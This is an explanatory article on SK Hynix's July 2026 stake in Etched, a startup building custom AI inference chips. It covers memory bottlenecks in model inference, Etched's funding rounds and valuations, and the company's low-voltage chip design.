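# SK Hynix's Investment in Etched and the Case for Custom Inference Chips

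## How AI models are run and why memory limits them

Etched is a startup in San Jose, California, that builds chips for inference, the running of trained AI models. In July 2026 SK Hynix, a South Korean company that makes the memory used beside AI processors, joined a $300 million investment in Etched. While an AI model is answering a question, the processor spends much of the time waiting for data from memory. The case for chips like Etched's, and a memory maker's interest in them, depend largely on this delay.

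A language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training runs text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Inference uses the weights to answer requests, without changing them. Training takes a long time but eventually ends, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, argue that the cost of inference determines whether AI pays for itself. Both work at Google, which designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Most other companies run their models on GPUs, programmable processors that come mainly from Nvidia and are used for both training and inference. Ma and Patterson wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU or a TPU solely for language-model inference.

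### Prefill and decode

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a user pastes in a report of 4,000 tokens and asks for a summary. The model first processes all 4,000 tokens at once, a phase called prefill. In the next phase, called decode, it writes the summary one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Both phases need about the same arithmetic per token, roughly one multiplication and one addition for every weight the token uses. But during prefill, the processor can fetch a weight once and apply it to all 4,000 tokens. During decode, it has to fetch the weight again for each token, because the weights take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes and don't fit in the processor's on-chip memory.

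Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, explain this with the roofline model, a standard tool for finding what limits a computation's speed. The model compares the number of operations a task performs per byte it reads with the number the chip can perform in the time it takes to read a byte. If the task's number is lower than the chip's, the limit is memory speed, and if it is higher, the limit is arithmetic speed.

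In round numbers, a hypothetical chip might perform 4,000 trillion operations a second and read 8 terabytes (TB) a second, which is 500 operations for each byte read. If each weight takes one byte, decode for a single user performs about two operations per byte, so the arithmetic units are busy less than half a percent of the time. Prefill of the 4,000-token report performs about 8,000 operations per byte, so memory speed does not limit it.

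Measurements on real hardware support this. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HBM Is Not All You Need*, ran prompts of about 4,000 tokens on an Nvidia A100 and found that prefill used only about 3% of its memory bandwidth (the rate at which a processor can read from memory). Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, measured the power draw of Nvidia H100s as they served a 70-billion-parameter model to 32 users. The chips averaged 634 watts in prefill and 240 watts in decode, as one would expect if most of the arithmetic circuitry is idle during decode. But decode also used only 32% of the peak memory bandwidth. Adiletta and colleagues attribute this to the delays in launching many small operations, the time each memory access takes, and slow movement of data within the chip. So "limited by memory" is a fair summary of decode, but a chip with faster memory will not automatically use all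 of the added bandwidth.

The gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth has been growing for years. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. As a partial remedy, operators now commonly run prefill and decode on separate servers, so that each phase can have hardware and settings that suit it.

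### The KV cache

Decode has to read the KV cache as well as the weights. The cache holds two sets of intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token. The model needs these to relate a new token to the text so far, and storing them avoids recomputing them at each step. Prefill stores the prompt's keys and values in the cache. Each decode step then reads the whole cache and adds one more entry.

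For an ordinary model the size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys plus values, and the heads are parallel copies of the lookup. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, needs about 330 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. Patel and Singh calculate 1.3 gigabytes (GB) for a conversation of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000. The model's weights take up 140 GB, so four users with long conversations need more memory for their caches than for the model itself. Newer designs shrink the cache by letting heads share keys and values or by storing them in compressed form, which can cut it by roughly a factor of ten. It still grows with every token.

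### HBM and SRAM

Most AI processors keep the weights and the cache in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, but its chips are stacked on top of one another. The stack sits right beside the processor, and more than a thousand wires connect the two. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) gives the memory capacity of Nvidia's GB200 as 192 GB and its bandwidth as 8 TB per second.

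HBM is expensive. Wei and colleagues put the current generation, HBM3E, at roughly $15 per GB, about three times the price of the memory on graphics cards. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM per GB rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025, while that of standard DRAM fell by almost half from 2022 to 2025. All memory prices surged in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the two to keep diverging in the long run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that HBM's share of component spending on the main AI chips rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

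The alternative is SRAM, which manufacturers build into the processor chip. It is much faster than HBM but holds much less data. NVIDIA lists 500 megabytes of SRAM at 150 TB per second for its Groq 3 LPU, a chip that relies on SRAM for decode. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* gives 22 TB per second for the HBM in NVIDIA's Rubin generation of GPUs, so the SRAM is about seven times as fast. But a GB200 holds 384 times as much data as the Groq chip's SRAM.

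SRAM is built into the processor, so it has no convenient price per GB to compare with HBM's $15, but its cost is reflected in the number of chips a model needs. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB, which would fit in the HBM of one GB200 GPU with room to spare. Storing it in SRAM would take 280 chips with 500 MB each, more than one of Nvidia's 256-chip Groq racks holds, and would leave no room for the KV cache. Ma and Patterson consider SRAM alone insufficient for this reason, noting that Cerebras and Groq both started with only SRAM and later had to add external DRAM. Etched uses both SRAM and HBM.

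### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. Take a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and stores each in one byte. To produce a token for one user, the chip must read 37 GB. At 8 TB per second that takes

37 GB ÷ 8,000 GB per second ≈ 4.6 milliseconds

and so the user receives at most about 216 tokens a second. Faster arithmetic would not change this. Ten times the bandwidth would: the read would take 0.46 milliseconds, and the ceiling would rise to about 2,160 tokens a second.

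Real systems fall well short of such ceilings. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* fits a calculation of this kind to 111 benchmark runs on Nvidia GPUs. In the best fit, the systems reach 30% of their rated bandwidth and lose another 5 milliseconds at every step to fixed delays, such as communication between chips. With those two corrections, the user in the example gets about 49 tokens a second at 8 TB per second and about 153 at 80 TB per second. Ten times the bandwidth gives only about three times the speed because the fixed delay now takes up most of the time per token. A chip designed for decode would have its own delays, perhaps much smaller ones, but its designers have to reduce them as well as increase bandwidth.

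Software can also partly overcome the memory limit. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one read of the weights can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the best versions triple decode throughput at a given number of users.

### Batching

The more important software remedy is batching, which means serving many users in the same step. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to one token from every user. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time for one step, in the simplest case, as whichever of these is longer:

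- reading the weights: bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ bandwidth
- doing the arithmetic: 2 × parameters × users ÷ operations per second

The reading time does not depend on the number of users, so adding users does not slow generation until the computing time equals the reading time. For the assumed chip with 4,000 trillion operations a second, that happens at 250 users. A batch of 64 is well below that limit, so each user still gets 216 tokens a second, and the total rises from 216 to about 13,800 tokens a second.

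This leaves out the KV cache. Users share the weights, but each has a separate conversation and so a separate cache, and the chip has to read all of them at every step. Suppose each cache takes up 0.28 GB, which is Epoch AI's estimate for about 8,500 tokens on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a compressed cache. The trade-off then looks like this on a chip with 192 GB of memory:

| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
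|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 GB | 4.7 ms | 215 | 215 |
| 64 | 55 GB | 6.8 ms | 146 | 9,300 |
| 256 | 108 GB | 13.5 ms | 74 | 18,900 |
| 550 | 190 GB | 23.7 ms | 42 | 23,200 |

As the batch grows, throughput (the total for all users) rises while interactivity (the speed each user sees) falls. The memory is full at around 550 users, so the batch cannot grow further. With conversations of 128,000 tokens, the same memory would be full at about 37 users, each still getting 42 tokens a second, for a total of around 1,500 tokens a second. Long conversations therefore strain memory capacity as well as memory speed.

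### Mixture of experts

The table assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many leading models instead use a mixture of experts (MoE), in which a large part of each layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The 37 billion in the example comes from DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model with 671 billion parameters. Each token uses only 37 billion of them because the router picks 8 of the 256 experts in a layer (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

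For a single user this is a great saving. In a batch much of it disappears, because different users' tokens go to different experts, and the chip has to read every expert that any of them needs. If the router chose at random, the expected number of distinct experts would be

m × [1 − (1 − k/m)^B]

for m experts, k of them per token and B users. Park, Jeun and colleagues (2026), in *SlimWise*, give this formula. With 8 of 256 experts and 64 users it comes to 87% of the experts. Routers in fact favour some experts over others, which lowers the number somewhat: when Park and colleagues measured a model with the same 8-of-256 arrangement, a batch of 64 read about 75% of the expert weights. *XShare* (2026) reports 95% at the same batch size, so the share evidently varies between models and workloads, but it is high either way.

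Put the 75% into the example. Of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, about 655 billion must belong to the experts that the router chooses among, and 16 billion to parts that every token uses. A step for 64 users then reads about 507 GB instead of 37. Leaving the caches aside again, that takes 63 milliseconds at 8 TB per second. Each user gets 16 tokens a second and the total is about 1,000. Batching has multiplied throughput by less than five, where a dense model of 37 billion parameters would have gained the full factor of 64. (A system able to hold 671 GB would need at least four GB200 GPUs and would have four times the bandwidth, so the ratios matter here more than the speeds.)

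MoE still helps, because a dense model with all 671 billion parameters would be even slower, at 12 tokens a second for each of the 64 users and about 760 in total. Epoch AI likewise finds that an MoE is cheaper to serve than a dense model of the same total size, but more expensive than a dense model with only as many parameters as the MoE uses for each token.

Choosing a fair dense model for comparison is harder. In *The qs Inequality*, Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026) compare MoE models with dense models of equal quality and find that MoE has two disadvantages in decode. First, the router splits the batch among the experts, so with 64 users each expert in DeepSeek-V3 would handle two tokens on average. Second, all the experts have to stay in memory, which leaves less room for KV caches and reduces the maximum batch size. They estimate that a dense model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would deliver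 4.5 times its throughput in conversations of 128,000 tokens. That number comes from a cost model and depends on an extrapolation about how large the equally good dense model would need to be, so I would not rely on the exact figure. The two disadvantages themselves are much better supported, and they mean that the popularity of MoE makes memory capacity and bandwidth matter more for inference.

Operators deal with this memory limit mostly by spreading one copy of a model over many chips, which pools the chips' bandwidth and allows much larger batches. Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, uses a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs with a combined memory bandwidth of 576 TB per second. At half a byte per parameter, the rack can in principle read the entire model in 0.9 milliseconds. However, the chips must exchange a lot of data, and Ma and Patterson rank the delay in that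 communication as the second major obstacle in decode, after memory.

### Throughput against interactivity

Every system can trade interactivity for throughput, or the reverse, so a single number is a poor measure of how good it is. Engineers run the system at many batch sizes and settings and plot the results, with interactivity on the horizontal axis and throughput on the vertical axis. The last two columns of the table above would give four points on this chart, running from top left to bottom right.

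SemiAnalysis' *Interactivity*, a glossary entry for the research firm's public InferenceX benchmark, defines interactivity as tokens per second per user. At 50 tokens per second, a user gets a new token every 20 milliseconds. The wait before the first token depends largely on prefill and is measured separately. Throughput is usually divided by the number of GPUs so that large and small systems can share a chart. The analyst discards any point that is worse than another on both axes. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier, the curve along which more of one quantity always means less of the other. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*, from the industry body behind the best-known AI hardware benchmarks, uses the same two axes.

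The best point on the curve depends on the product. A voice assistant or a coding tool needs fast answers for each user, while a company summarizing documents overnight can accept slower ones for a lower cost per token. One system may lead at the fast end of the chart and another at the cheap end, so comparisons are meaningful only at equal interactivity. Otherwise, someone could test the chip in the table with 550 users and an identical chip with 64, and report that the first had two and a half times the throughput of the second.

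## The July 2026 funding round and SK Hynix's part in it

Gavin Uberti, Chris Zhu and Robert Wachen started Etched in 2022 and dropped out of Harvard to build it. The company designs its own chips but sells them only in complete racks with cooling, networking and software. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's processors, manufactures the chips. After announcing a $120 million investment in 2024, Etched worked mostly out of public view until 30 June 2026. That day Etched (2026) announced a working chip, a staff of more than 400 and over $1 billion in signed customer contracts. Some of the staff had come from Nvidia and SK Hynix.

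SK Hynix is far larger than Etched and is the world's biggest supplier of memory for AI chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI chip startup Etched more than doubles valuation to $10.3B* (2026). Its market value passed $1 trillion in 2026. TNW's *SK Hynix joins the trillion-dollar club, powered by Nvidia’s HBM4 orders* attributes the rise to Nvidia's demand for HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. The Etched investment was small by SK Hynix's standards. On 7 August, two weeks after the announcement, its board approved about 54 trillion won for two new factories, according to 권 (2026) in *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자*. That is about $37 billion at the exchange rate of early 2026, more than a hundred times the whole Etched round.

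### The terms

On 23 July 2026, Etched announced that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of $10.3 billion. The round was a Series C, the third in the usual lettered sequence of startup share sales. Sequoia Capital, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led it. Etched (2026) named four other participants: the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the trading firm Jane Street, an investor called Diffusion, and SK Hynix. Reuters' *AI chip startup Etched raises $300 million at $10.3 billion valuation* (2026) lists the same five investors. Converge Digest adds a sixth, Argo, which is on neither Etched's list nor Sequoia's.

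Most of the July coverage focused on the valuation and mentioned SK Hynix in passing. On 1 August, TechRadar named SK Hynix in a headline, *$10 billion startup gets SK Hynix backing to build a transformer*. The article describes the July round, not a second investment.

Etched plans to spend the money building more racks and installing them for customers. It had set up a factory in Taiwan earlier in the year and had just opened an 80,000-square-foot building in Milpitas with 10 megawatts of power. The building will house a laboratory for preparing new products for manufacture and a line for mounting components on circuit boards, to speed up prototyping and production. In June Etched had described a path to "gigawatt-scale" in 2027. A gigawatt is a hundred times the power of the Milpitas site, so $300 million would cover only an early part of that expansion.

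### The size of the stake

Articles about the round value Etched at either $10 billion or $10.3 billion, and both figures are correct. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Etched* gives the "pre-money" valuation of $10 billion, which excludes the new investment. Adding the $300 million gives the post-money valuation of $10.3 billion, which Etched used. *Au abandonat Harvard pentru a construi un cip AI*, from the Romanian business site StartupCafe, explains the two figures the same way.

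The post-money figure is the one to use for working out how much of the company the investors bought:

$300 million ÷ $10,300 million ≈ 2.9%

Nobody has published how the participants divided this 2.9%. A lead investor normally makes the largest investment in a round. If Sequoia did so here, SK Hynix paid less than half of the total, or under $150 million for under 1.5% of Etched. An equal split among the five investors that Etched named would have given each about 0.6% for $60 million. SK Hynix may have paid much less than that, and each $10 million bought only about 0.1%.

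SK Hynix probably owned no Etched shares before July. It was not on the list of investors Etched published on 30 June, and first appeared on the July list. Etched introduces these lists with the word "including", so SK Hynix could conceivably have had a small holding earlier, but a startup would have little reason to leave out the largest maker of AI memory.

A stake of this size carries little voting power. Small shareholders in startups sometimes negotiate other rights, such as a board seat or regular access to technical information, but Etched announced no such rights for SK Hynix.

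### What the companies have not disclosed

Etched has not published how much SK Hynix invested, which SK Hynix entity holds the shares, or any agreement to supply memory. Its July announcement includes statements from a Sequoia partner and two of Etched's founders, but none from SK Hynix. Korean news coverage does not appear to include an amount or a company statement either. A figure is most likely to appear in the periodic reports that South Korean companies file with their financial regulator, although a stake held through a subsidiary could be harder to find there.

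An earlier SK Hynix investment shows how much companies sometimes disclose in such cases. In April 2026 SK Hynix bought a stake in Semidynamics, a Barcelona company that also designs inference chips. Semidynamics (2026) called this a strategic investment and announced a joint technical project to look for ways to fit its chip design to SK Hynix's future memory. The announcement quoted Heejin Chung, the head of venture investment at SK Hynix's American subsidiary, but did not commit SK Hynix to any deliveries.

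In the other case, Etched's own, the company listed its earlier investors in June and singled out a "strategic investment" from VentureTech Alliance. It presented the financing as a sign of a deep partnership with the world's leading chip manufacturer, meaning TSMC. Three weeks later it listed SK Hynix, another key supplier, alongside the financial investors, with no such description. The difference suggests that the July investment came without a supply agreement, but the evidence is weak. Memory contracts are often confidential, and SK Hynix may have preferred not to publicize a special arrangement with a competitor of its most prominent customer, Nvidia.

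It is also unclear which SK Hynix entity bought the shares. Early in 2026 SK Hynix was setting up a company in the United States to invest in AI, and committed $10 billion to it. Asia Today's *‘넥스트 HBM’ 넘어 AI생태계 큰 그림… 美 투자 본궤도 올라* reports that SK Hynix will pay this money in stages, as the new company finds suitable investments and needs the cash. The company was to invest first in chip architecture and software that improve whole AI systems, and later expand to data centers more broadly. Etched fits the first category well, but no public source connects the Etched shares to this company. The venture team at the American subsidiary, which spoke for SK Hynix on Semidynamics, is an equally plausible buyer.

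### How much Etched has raised in total

TechRadar puts Etched's total funding after the July round at $925.4 million, while Etched gives it as over $1 billion. The difference comes from rounds that Etched did not announce when they took place. TechRadar adds up four investments:

$5.4 million (2023) + $120 million (2024) + $500 million (2025) + $300 million (July 2026) = $925.4 million

But Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters*, a page on the company's website, reports $800 million "across four unannounced financings". The latest was the $500 million round of December 2025. TechRadar's sum leaves out the other three, which were worth about $300 million together. Including them brings the total after the July round to about $1.23 billion.

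This assumes that the $800 million excludes the investments announced in 2023 and 2024. Etched's wording in June left that unclear, but the total it published in August confirms it. By then Etched had raised another $700 million and gave its overall funding as $1.9 billion. The rounds add up to $1.93 billion if the two early investments are counted separately from the $800 million, and to $1.8 billion if they are part of it.

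### The August round and the October talks

On 18 August, 26 days after the Series C, Etched (2026) announced the $700 million round at a valuation of $21 billion. Jane Street, which had become Etched's first customer, led the round. It was already a shareholder (TNW, *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street*). Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz invested again, and other participants included Kleiner Perkins, Tiger Global, Bain Capital Ventures and Blackstone. Neither Etched nor Axios' *Pro Rata Premium First Look* (2026) lists SK Hynix as a participant. Etched still counted it among its investors, so SK Hynix seems to have kept its July shares without buying more.

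Etched did not specify whether the $21 billion included the new money. Its figures for December and July did, so this one probably does too. In that case the company was worth $20.3 billion just before the August investment, and the shares sold in July had risen by a factor of

$20.3 billion ÷ $10.3 billion ≈ 1.97

An investor who had paid $60 million in July would have held shares worth about $118 million on paper. If the $21 billion valuation excluded the new money, the shares would have been worth 2.04 times their July price. Both calculations assume that Etched issued no other shares between the two sales. The August sale also diluted the earlier shareholders slightly, reducing the 2.9% stake sold in July to 2.8%.

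On 17 July, six days before Etched announced the Series C, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was raising money from Sequoia at a $10 billion valuation and already preparing a separate round at around $20 billion. Etched was arranging both rounds at once, so the higher valuation doesn't mean the company doubled in worth over four weeks. According to the Journal's report, as summarized in PYMNTS's *AI Chip Startup Etched Eyes $20 Billion Valuation*, back-to-back rounds have become more common during the AI boom and show how much bargaining power sought-after startups have. Infobae, an Argentine news site, describes such rounds as a single financing split into parts at different prices.

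Seen this way, Etched raised $1 billion over the summer for about 6.1% of the company, at an average valuation of roughly $16 billion. SK Hynix was among the investors who paid the lower price. It is not public whether SK Hynix knew about the higher price when it agreed to invest.

The table gives the full sequence. The multiples compare the published valuations, which is how most news reports calculate them.

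| Date | New money | Valuation | Multiple of previous valuation | SK Hynix named as participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $500 million | $5 billion | – | No |
| 23 July 2026 | $300 million | $10.3 billion | 2.1 | Yes |
| 18 August 2026 | $700 million | $21 billion | 2.0 | No |
| October 2026 (talks only) | Not settled | $40–50 billion | 1.9–2.4 | – |

In October the technology news site TechCrunch reported that investors were offering to invest in Etched at a valuation of $40 billion to $50 billion. According to Infobae's account of that report, the talks were at an early stage, the terms could still change, and Etched declined to comment. One person familiar with the talks told TechCrunch that a round about as large as the August one would leave Etched with enough cash for up to three and a half years.

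The talks had produced no publicly reported deal by early December. On 20 October, UA.News' *Tenstorrent raises $1.5 billion at a $6.2 billion valuation*, an article about a competing chip startup, mentioned only offers starting at $40 billion. A sale at that valuation would make the July shares worth nearly four times what SK Hynix and the other investors paid, but $21 billion is the last valuation at which Etched is known to have sold shares.

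## The case for a custom inference chip, as Etched and its investors make it

Most of the people who have argued publicly for Etched's approach own part of the company. Raghuram and Wang (2026) make the fullest economic case in *How to Win the Largest Market in AI*, an essay that Andreessen Horowitz published on the day of the July round. They argue that inference has become large and uniform enough to justify its own hardware. Etched proposes to make such hardware better than a GPU by running the arithmetic at a much lower voltage and joining the fast memory of many chips.

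### When special-purpose hardware pays

People buy general-purpose machines while a computing job is new and changing, because nobody knows what the next program will need. Once the job is very large and stable, a machine built only for that job can do it faster and more cheaply. Raghuram and Wang call this the "specialization turn". Graphics moved from the CPU, a computer's general processor, to the GPU. Internet traffic moved from CPUs to switch chips from companies like Broadcom. Google began developing the TPU for neural networks in the early 2010s, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft later designed AI chips of their own.

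The GPU is an awkward example, though. It began as a graphics chip and came to run AI because Nvidia made it programmable. Raghuram and Wang themselves credit the GPU's flexibility with making the AI era possible.

A custom chip is worth designing only if a job needs enough copies for the saving on each to cover the design cost. Reiner Pope, the chief executive of MatX, a competing startup, gave Dwarkesh Patel an example in a 2026 podcast interview. An FPGA, a chip that its owner can rewire after buying it, costs about $10,000, even for the first one. The first copy of a custom chip for the same job costs $30 million, but each later copy costs about a tenth as much as an FPGA and uses less energy. If each copy saves $9,000, the custom design pays for itself after about 3,300 copies. An FPGA is still the better choice for someone whose job changes every month. GPUs waste less than FPGAs, so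 a custom AI chip that replaces a GPU saves less per copy and needs a bigger market.

In 2024 Etched thought the inference market was already big enough to justify a custom chip. It put the cost of a custom chip project at $50 million to $100 million and the cost of inference for a leading model at over $10 billion, so a 1% improvement would pay for the chip. Its estimate of the project's cost was too low. By August 2026 Etched had raised $1.9 billion, which has to cover racks, software and factories as well as the chip. Saving that much on a $10 billion bill would take a 19% improvement.

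But the market has also grown. Raghuram and Wang report that Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, about 300 times as many as two years earlier. They also think GPUs are poorly suited to the fastest-growing uses. GPUs rely on batching, which makes each user wait longer, while people who use coding agents want speed. The large cloud companies designed their custom chips for their own workloads, so Etched's possible customers are smaller cloud companies, governments and AI labs that don't have chip teams.

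Raghuram and Wang expect tokens per watt to decide who wins these customers. They argue that data centers now run short of electricity before they run short of money, so a chip that produces twice as many tokens per watt doubles what a site can sell. The electricity bill matters much less, because a kilowatt used all year costs about $700 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while a leading AI processor costs tens of thousands of dollars. Where operators can still get more power, the chip's price therefore matters more than its efficiency. Hamid (2026) names both tokens per dollar and tokens per watt as measures in *Etched*, written for Kleiner Perkins, which invested in August.

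It is harder to show that inference has a stable form. Sequoia Capital wrote in its essay on the July round that models change every few weeks. Conversations get longer, researchers keep reinventing attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones), and the mix of dense and MoE models keeps shifting. A chip takes years to develop, so its designers have to guess which features of inference will last, and Etched has changed its mind about which ones will.

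### From Sohu to a general inference system

Etched first bet on the transformer, the model design behind ChatGPT and nearly every other leading language model. In June 2024 it announced Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers. Etched listed models that Sohu could not run, including those that choose Instagram ads and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2. If a new design replaced transformers, it wrote, "our chips will be useless." Uberti said, "If transformers go away, we'll die," as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Transformer model chipmaker Etched.ai raises $120M to challenge Nvidia’s market dominance* (2024).

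In return, Etched expected to fit far more arithmetic circuits on each chip. It estimated that a circuit for one multiplication and addition takes 10,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100 has about 270,000 such circuits in its matrix units, so they use 2.7 billion of its 80 billion transistors, or 3.4%. Etched blamed the low share on programmability. That explains only part of it, because the other 97% includes on-chip memory and connections to HBM and other chips, which an inference chip also needs. Still, a chip with the same number of transistors that used 10% of them for these circuits would have about three times as many circuits.

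Specializing also saved on software. Etched wrote that makers of other AI chips had spent billions of dollars on programs to translate customers' code, while Sohu needed software only for transformers.

Etched argued in the same post that arithmetic, rather than memory, limited inference. Its example was a batch for Llama 3 70B that combined one user's 2,048-token prompt with the next token for 127 other users. By Etched's figures, the step takes 304 trillion operations and reads 212 GB, or about 1,400 operations per byte. The hypothetical chip discussed earlier can do 500 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so arithmetic would limit it on this step.

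The result depends on short answers. Etched assumed 128 tokens of output per prompt, so a batch of 127 users finishes about one answer, and starts one new prompt, at every step. If each answer ran to 16,000 tokens, as answers from models that reason at length can, a new prompt would arrive only about once in 128 steps. The average step would then process 143 tokens instead of 2,175, and perform fewer than 100 operations per byte. Adiletta and colleagues also describe reasoning models as producing long outputs, doing little arithmetic per byte and needing much more memory bandwidth. A chip with high arithmetic capacity but ordinary memory would therefore suit these models badly.

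By 2026 Etched had dropped both positions. In June it presented a new memory system as one of its two main inventions, and in July Etched (2026) called its hardware "architecture-agnostic". It reported running DeepSeek and Qwen, which are MoE transformers, and Mamba, which is a state-space model rather than a transformer. Mamba keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens and updates it with each new token, instead of storing keys and values for every one. State-space models were the first of the threats Etched had named in 2024, so running one is a real change, although Etched has not published how fast Mamba runs.

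Etched has not explained publicly when or why it changed course. The Pioneers of AI podcast episode *Etched is ready to disrupt the AI chip market, with Gavin Uberti* (March 2025) still described a big bet on transformers. Hamid writes only that the original idea "expanded to inference more broadly" as the market evolved. Neither the June nor the July announcement mentions Sohu, so it is unclear how much of the older design remains in the current chip.

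Much of the coverage still describes the old design. Lena Park of Forkast called the chip Sohu in an article about the July round. TechRadar's Apple News headline for Udinmwen's *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips* (2026) described Etched as building "a transformer that does just one thing", which confuses the chip with the models it runs. Even Radical, an investor, refers to a "transformer-native architecture" on its page *Etched*. Wachen has had to correct the impression that the system runs only a few models, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia rival Etched doubles its value to $10.3B in seven months* (2026).

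The change reduces the company's risk but weakens its original argument, because a chip that runs any architecture needs broader software and some of the control circuitry that Sohu was supposed to do without. In July, Etched's *Accelerating Inference* (2026) invited applications from people who could train AI models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a chip. Etched can still leave out circuits that only training needs, but most of its advantage now has to come from the low voltage and the shared memory, which would help with almost any large model.

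### Low Voltage Inference

Etched's first invention addresses heat. A chip draws more power as its arithmetic units get busier, and all of that power turns into heat. When a GPU reaches its limit, it lowers its clock speed (the number of steps its circuits take per second), which is called throttling.

Independent measurements confirm that GPUs do this. *XWind* (2026) tested Nvidia's H100, B200 and 80 GB A100, and found that raising the clock setting beyond a certain point no longer sped up inference because the GPU had reached its power limit. An older 40 GB A100 showed no such ceiling. *PACER* (2026) found that large matrix multiplications caused the most throttling. Capping the clock in advance at a well-chosen speed improved performance by 3% to 7%, and came within 3% of using an ideal cap for every operation. Better clock management can therefore recover only a little performance, and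 a chip has to use less energy per operation to go much further.

Most of that energy goes into switching. A wire in a chip stores a 1 as a small electric charge, and when the 1 becomes a 0 the circuit drains the charge away. The power this takes follows a standard formula, given in *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018):

power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Capacitance measures how much charge the wires and transistors hold at a given voltage. The clock speed determines how many operations happen per second, so the energy per operation depends only on capacitance and the square of the voltage. Halving the voltage cuts that energy to a quarter. Etched says its arithmetic blocks run at under half the voltage of most AI chips, and calls the method Low Voltage Inference (LVI).

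Unfortunately, low voltage also makes transistors slower. Each transistor has a threshold voltage, around which it turns on, and the closer the supply gets to that threshold the more slowly the transistor switches. The same survey gives the maximum clock speed as

clock speed ∝ (voltage − threshold)^α ÷ voltage

where α depends on the manufacturing process. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 volts and α is 1.3. Lowering the supply from 0.8 to 0.4 volts then cuts the clock speed to about a quarter. Each arithmetic unit does a quarter of the work at a quarter of the energy per operation, so it draws a sixteenth of the power. Sixteen such units use as much power as one did before, and together they do four times as much work.

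The fourfold gain thus requires sixteen times as many units. Arithmetic units take up only 3.4% of the H100's transistors, but sixteen times as many would take up 54%, which leaves little room for anything else. Eight times as many would take up 27% and deliver twice the work for half the power. A designer who wants to use low voltage therefore has to save space elsewhere on the chip, and saving that space may be the most useful thing that specializing in inference still offers Etched.

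Real circuits gain less than the formula suggests. Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, laid out a small array of 1,024 multiply-and-add units for a 2-nanometer process, more advanced than the one Etched uses, and simulated it at four voltages:

| Voltage | Maximum clock speed | Clock speed with allowance for threshold variation | Power |
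|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 V | 2.8 GHz | – | 532 mW |
| 0.7 V | 2.1 GHz | – | 254 mW |
| 0.5 V | 1.3 GHz | 1.0 GHz | about 90 mW |
| 0.4 V | 0.6 GHz | 0.4 GHz | about 20 mW |

The array performed 1.5 times as many operations per watt at 0.5 volts as at 0.7 volts, and twice as many at 0.4 volts. If energy per operation had simply fallen with the square of the voltage, the gains would have been 2.0 and 3.1 times. They were smaller partly because Maras and colleagues assumed that SRAM, which becomes unreliable at low voltage, stays at a higher voltage. Etched likewise claims the low voltage only for its "math blocks".

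HBM and the links between chips don't benefit from LVI either, which limits the gain for the whole system. If arithmetic used 60% of a system's power, cutting arithmetic power to a quarter would reduce the total to 55% and give 1.8 times the work per watt. Arithmetic's share would be smaller in decode because the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Etched therefore recommends LVI for high-throughput work, and Sachidananda, a partner at Etched's investor Radical Ventures, links it to workloads with a lot of prefill in *The Future of AI Inference*.

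### Clock speed

In July SiliconANGLE reported that the lower voltage lets Etched's chip run at higher clock frequencies than GPUs. This is very probably a misunderstanding, because a given circuit needs a higher voltage to run at a faster clock speed. In the simulations by Maras and colleagues, lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.4 volts cut the clock speed by almost 80%.

A GPU rarely has to throttle so heavily that it becomes slower than a low-voltage chip, though this is possible in principle. GPUs lower their voltage along with their clock speed, and *GreenLLM* (2025) estimates that their power therefore falls with roughly the cube of the clock speed. At that rate, a GPU that exceeds its power limit by 25% only has to slow down by about 7%.

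In its announcements, Etched claims that its chip fits more arithmetic within the same power limit and can keep all of it running without throttling. It has not claimed a faster clock. SiliconANGLE's June article, *Inference chip startup Etched launches with $800M in funding* (2026), was closer to Etched's claim when it reported that the chip does not have to lower its clock rate. The Next Web also gets the main point right when it writes that low voltage lets Etched pack in more transistors.

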